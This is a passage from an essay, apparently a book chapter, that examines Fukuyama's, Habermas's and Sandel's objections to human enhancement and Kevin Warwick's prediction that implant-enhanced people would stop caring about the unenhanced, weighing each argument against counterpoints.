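The best-known warnings about a posthuman future came early in this century and were mainly about drugs and genetic modification. *Cosmos-politanism*, a history of transhumanist ideas about world order, lists Francis Fukuyama, Jürgen Habermas and Michael Sandel among those who drew attention to the political and moral implications of these technologies. Not all of their arguments apply to machines.

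Fukuyama, an American political scientist, called transhumanism the world's most dangerous idea. He thought equal rights rested on a belief that all people share an essential human quality beneath their differences in looks and intelligence. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) he called this quality "Factor X" and said it couldn't be reduced to reason, language or any other single trait. People who changed themselves enough might no longer share it, and might claim more rights than the rest.

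This applies to implants as much as to genes, because the claim to superior rights would come from superior ability, whatever its source. But it is open to Hull's question. Rights don't seem to need a shared essence, since people with severe brain damage have them despite lacking many typical human traits. Fukuyama's argument is stronger as a prediction. Even if equality doesn't depend on a shared essence, many people may believe it does, and a visible gap in ability could weaken their support for equality.

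Habermas, a German philosopher, worried about children whose parents had chosen their genes. Such a child might not feel that he was the sole author of his own life, because another person's intentions had shaped him before he could object. He also couldn't relate to his designer as an equal, since the two could never swap places. A child whose parents push him to play the violin can at least argue with them and later give it up.

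One reply is that nobody chooses their own genes, and having them set by chance is no better than having a parent choose them. Habermas thinks the difference is that a designed child has to answer to someone else's plan. That seems right as a description of how such a child might feel, though many might not mind.

Habermas's argument doesn't apply to an adult who chooses her own implant, because she decides on the change herself. But it would if her parents had the implant put in when she was three, or if its maker could alter it later. Control by the maker is in one respect worse than genetic selection, because parents choose a gene once, while a company could revise its plans for her every month.

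Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, argued in "The Case Against Perfection" (2004) that objections based on autonomy and fairness miss what is wrong with enhancement. He objected to the drive for mastery behind it, which he thought leaves people unable to see their talents as gifts and makes parents lose their openness to a child they didn't design. He also thought people would lose part of their reason to help one another, because those who know their success is partly luck are more willing to share it.

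Better control of upgrades would not satisfy Sandel. A woman whose implants passed all five tests, and who adjusted her mood and memory each morning to suit her plans, would be his worst case. He does seem to have noticed a real loss, since people who could delete every dull or painful mood might never find out what those moods were about. But medicine is also a form of mastery, and Sandel accepts it because it restores health. His argument therefore needs a firm line between therapy and enhancement, and that line is often blurred. The argument also seems better suited to parents who enhance their children than to adults who change themselves, since a man who learns Italian at 50 isn't failing to appreciate the abilities he already had.

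### Living alongside the enhanced

Kevin Warwick, a British engineer, expected enhanced people to stop listening to unenhanced people. *Homo Technologicus* (Warwick, 2016) sorts people who use technology into four groups. Three remain *Homo sapiens*: people who wear or carry the technology, people with implants outside the nervous system, and people whose brain implants treat a disease. The fourth group is his new species, *Homo technologicus*, whose members have a computer linked directly to the brain or nervous system that takes them well beyond normal human performance. They would not be a species in the lineage sense, since they would have ordinary babies, but Warwick's prediction doesn't depend on whether they are one.

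Warwick argues that a brain that is part machine would form its thoughts on a different basis from a human one. Its owner would have new senses, far better mathematical ability and direct communication with others like them, and so would come to hold different values. He compares an unenhanced person complaining to enhanced people with a cow that walks into a room and moos. People would ignore the cow, remove it from the room and soon have it killed.

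New abilities probably would change what people cared about, but it is a much stronger claim that enhanced people would care nothing for the unenhanced. Unenhanced people, however slow they seemed, could still make promises, vote and explain what they object to, which cows can't do. Many people also look after relatives who can no longer follow a conversation. But people kill cows in enormous numbers, including people who are kind to their families, so saying that clever beings are generally nice doesn't answer Warwick's cow example.

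His own experience gives his prediction little support. In 2002 surgeons implanted an array of electrodes in a nerve in his arm, although he was healthy. He used it to sense objects by ultrasound, to control a robotic hand in Britain from the United States, and to exchange simple signals between his nervous system and his wife's. He discusses this implant under the fourth group, yet he evidently went on caring about his wife. The implant was weak, he had it for only about three months, and it did none of his thinking, so his case doesn't show how a far more powerful one would affect someone. But it does suggest that joining a machine to the nervous system isn't enough to cause the change of values he predicts.

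Much would depend on whether the two groups mixed. If the enhanced had unenhanced parents and children, those ties would help keep their values from changing, as Hughes hopes. If upgrades cost as much as houses and only the rich had them, the enhanced might marry each other and live in the same few towns, and ordinary snobbery could then produce much of what Warwick fears. Laws protecting the unenhanced would be easiest to pass while the enhanced were still few and needed other people's votes.
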